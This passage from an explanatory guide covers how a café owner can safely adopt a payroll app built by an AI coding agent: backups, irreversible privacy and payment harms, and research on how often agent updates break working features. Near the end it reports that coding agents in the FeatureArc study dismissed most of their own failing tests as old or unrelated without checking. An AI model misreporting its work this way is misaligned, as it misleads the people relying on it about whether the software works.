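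To undo a bad update, she needs earlier copies of both the code and the data. Participants in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) reported that some tools, such as Lovable, kept earlier versions, but not all did. Restoring last week's code will not bring back shifts that the new code deleted. For that she has to restore last week's data, which loses everything her staff have entered since. She should have a nightly copy of the shifts in a form she can open without the app, such as a spreadsheet, and keep it where the agent cannot change it. She also needs to check that the backups work by restoring one to a test copy and comparing the total hours.

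### Harm that nobody can undo

All of these limits work only if someone can repair the damage, and some damage is permanent. Once Ben has seen Anna's wages, restoring a backup can't undo that. A trial period doesn't help either, because a leak on the first day reveals as much as a leak a year later.

This objection is correct for leaked data. The owner can only reduce the amount of data that could leak. An app that calculates pay does not need home addresses, and it does not need bank details until it makes payments. Replacing names with numbers would protect the staff from a stranger but not from Ben, who knows who closed up on Friday and could identify them from their shifts. The owner therefore needs evidence about privacy before entering real data, either from attacks on a test copy with invented staff or from someone who can examine the code.

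Payments are only partly reversible. The owner can send Ben his missing £36 the next day, but this does not refund the fee he paid when his rent payment failed. If she overpays him, she needs his cooperation to get the money back, and money sent to a stranger's account may be gone for good. She can prevent most of this harm by approving each week's payments before they leave the bank.

Her staff also never agreed to take part in a trial. She should ask them, but an employee may not feel free to refuse. She can make the trial fairer by taking the risk herself, paying whichever is higher of the app's and the spreadsheet's figures while it lasts and covering any costs that a mistake causes. The owner of a public booking site could not do this for thousands of strangers whose details it holds. The arrangement would also be inadequate where a mistake could lead to a wrong dose, because money cannot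 make up for that harm.

Staged use therefore supports trusting some of an app's functions much more than others. Twenty weeks of good drafts can justify relying on the app's calculations, but they don't justify giving it everyone's bank details.

### When acceptance lapses

The owner accepted a particular app, with particular data, for a particular use. If any of these changes, she has to decide again whether to accept the app, but she can keep any evidence the change does not affect.

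| What changed | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The software | The agent adds a page for tips | Every saved check, including those on pay and privacy |
| The data | The agent moves the shifts to a new database | The number of shifts and total hours before and after, and some old payslips |
| The use | The café starts opening until two on Fridays | Late shifts, and any spending cap set for the old hours |
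| The safeguards | The owner stops comparing the drafts with the rota | Whether the evidence is strong enough without her |

The coding agent that builds the software can also change. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes substantial drops in quality in released versions of a coding agent. The project's public tests checked that the agent functioned, but not how well it did its work. A year of good results from an agent is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the next change it makes will be good.

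### How often later changes break working features

When Vir and colleagues had three AI builders turn a task board into a whiteboard, the cards in all three apps stopped showing each task's status. All three also lost an earlier rule that a task could not go straight from "not started" to "finished". A user would discover that the rule was gone only by trying to break it.

*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) measured such breakage in apps fairly like the café's. Fourteen AI models each built 32 web apps and extended them through nine further requests, worded as an ordinary user would word them. An AI agent tested every version in a browser, each time repeating one test from an earlier request. Of the repeated tests that had passed before, 5.2% no longer fully passed, though some of these results were probably due to inconsistent judgement by the testing agent. Even so, an owner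 who keeps twenty checks may well find that one has stopped passing after a few more requests.

The risk accumulates over a long project. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models sequences of 20 requests based on the histories of 140 real projects. After each request, hidden tests checked the new feature and all the earlier ones, but the agent never saw the results. Depending on the model, 23% to 43% of runs broke something that had worked. If every request carried the same independent risk, that would be about 1.3% to 2.8% per request.

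*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, calls such breakage uncommon. It tested ten agents on tasks that each extended a single feature in two to ten stages. Among the runs in which each stage's new behaviour worked when the agent finished that stage, 7.3% failed a final test of the whole feature. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the tasks in *FeatureArc* averaged only 3.6 stages. Spread over three or four stages, 7.3% is about 2% per stage, which is within the range from the longer sequences.

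Longer maintenance is harder still. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models up to 20 rounds of work to reproduce changes that had taken real projects 233 days on average. Most models broke something in over three-quarters of the tasks, and only two avoided breaking anything in more than half. These results are from March 2026, and newer models from each company did better than older ones.

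Faults that nobody noticed did more harm in *FeatureArc* than new breakage. When one stage had worked, the new behaviour in the next stage worked 70.2% of the time. When the earlier stage had failed, it worked only 22.6% of the time, and in 94.9% of these cases the agent never noticed the earlier error. A similar gap remained when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, so differences in difficulty do not fully explain it. Cuadron and Gupta found that once an agent had repaired a mistake, it no longer harmed the next request. They advise users to try each feature before asking for another that depends on it. The café owner should therefore check that the software handles late shifts correctly before she asks for a monthly summary of them.

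### Which checks to keep

The owner should save her checks and their expected answers somewhere the agent cannot change them. The checks include the week of four ten-hour days, the shift from 22:00 to 02:00, the week of 37 hours and 50 minutes, and the attempt to open Anna's pay page as Ben. A machine can run most of them after every change. She should run them all even if she asked only for a new button, because damage to something the request did not mention was the most common cause of failure for nine of Cuadron and Gupta's ten models. Trying only the newest feature is also not enough, because 25.3% of the *FeatureArc* runs that passed the tests for their last stage failed the test of the whole feature.

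Saved checks also go out of date. If the owner raises the overtime rate to £19, her old check that five nine-hour days pay £570 fails, because the right answer is now £575, so she will notice and correct it. The rule that pay must be between £12 and £18 for each hour worked still passes, although its upper limit is now wrong. If she also introduces double pay on bank holidays, no saved check covers it. According to *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), coding agents update tests by running them and fixing the ones that fail, so they miss outdated tests that still pass and tests that nobody has written. The owner should reread her list whenever a pay rule changes.

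When a saved check fails, telling the agent helps. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, with a single message after each failed request saying only that verification had failed, 59% of sequences ended with everything working, up from 51%. In tests on two models, naming the failed test once helped about as much as saying three times that something was wrong. About 98% of the unnecessary repairs prompted by mistaken complaints left the software working. But the necessary repairs sometimes broke other things, so she should rerun every check afterwards.

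The agent may reply that the fault was there before the update. In *FeatureArc*, agents finished 367 stages with one of their own tests failing. They dismissed 321 of these failures as old or unrelated, but they had first run the same test on the earlier code in only 23 cases. The owner can find out by running her check on the previous version, which she has kept so that she can undo the update. If the check passes there, the update caused the fault.

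She should also decide in advance how many repairs to allow. Claude Code repaired almost every planted defect it had found in GUITAR-Bench, but failures that arise while an agent extends software can be much harder to fix. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that only 15.4% of failed stages recovered within two rounds of correction. After two failed repairs, she would probably do better to restore the previous version, use it to pay Friday's wages, and ask for the change again the following week.
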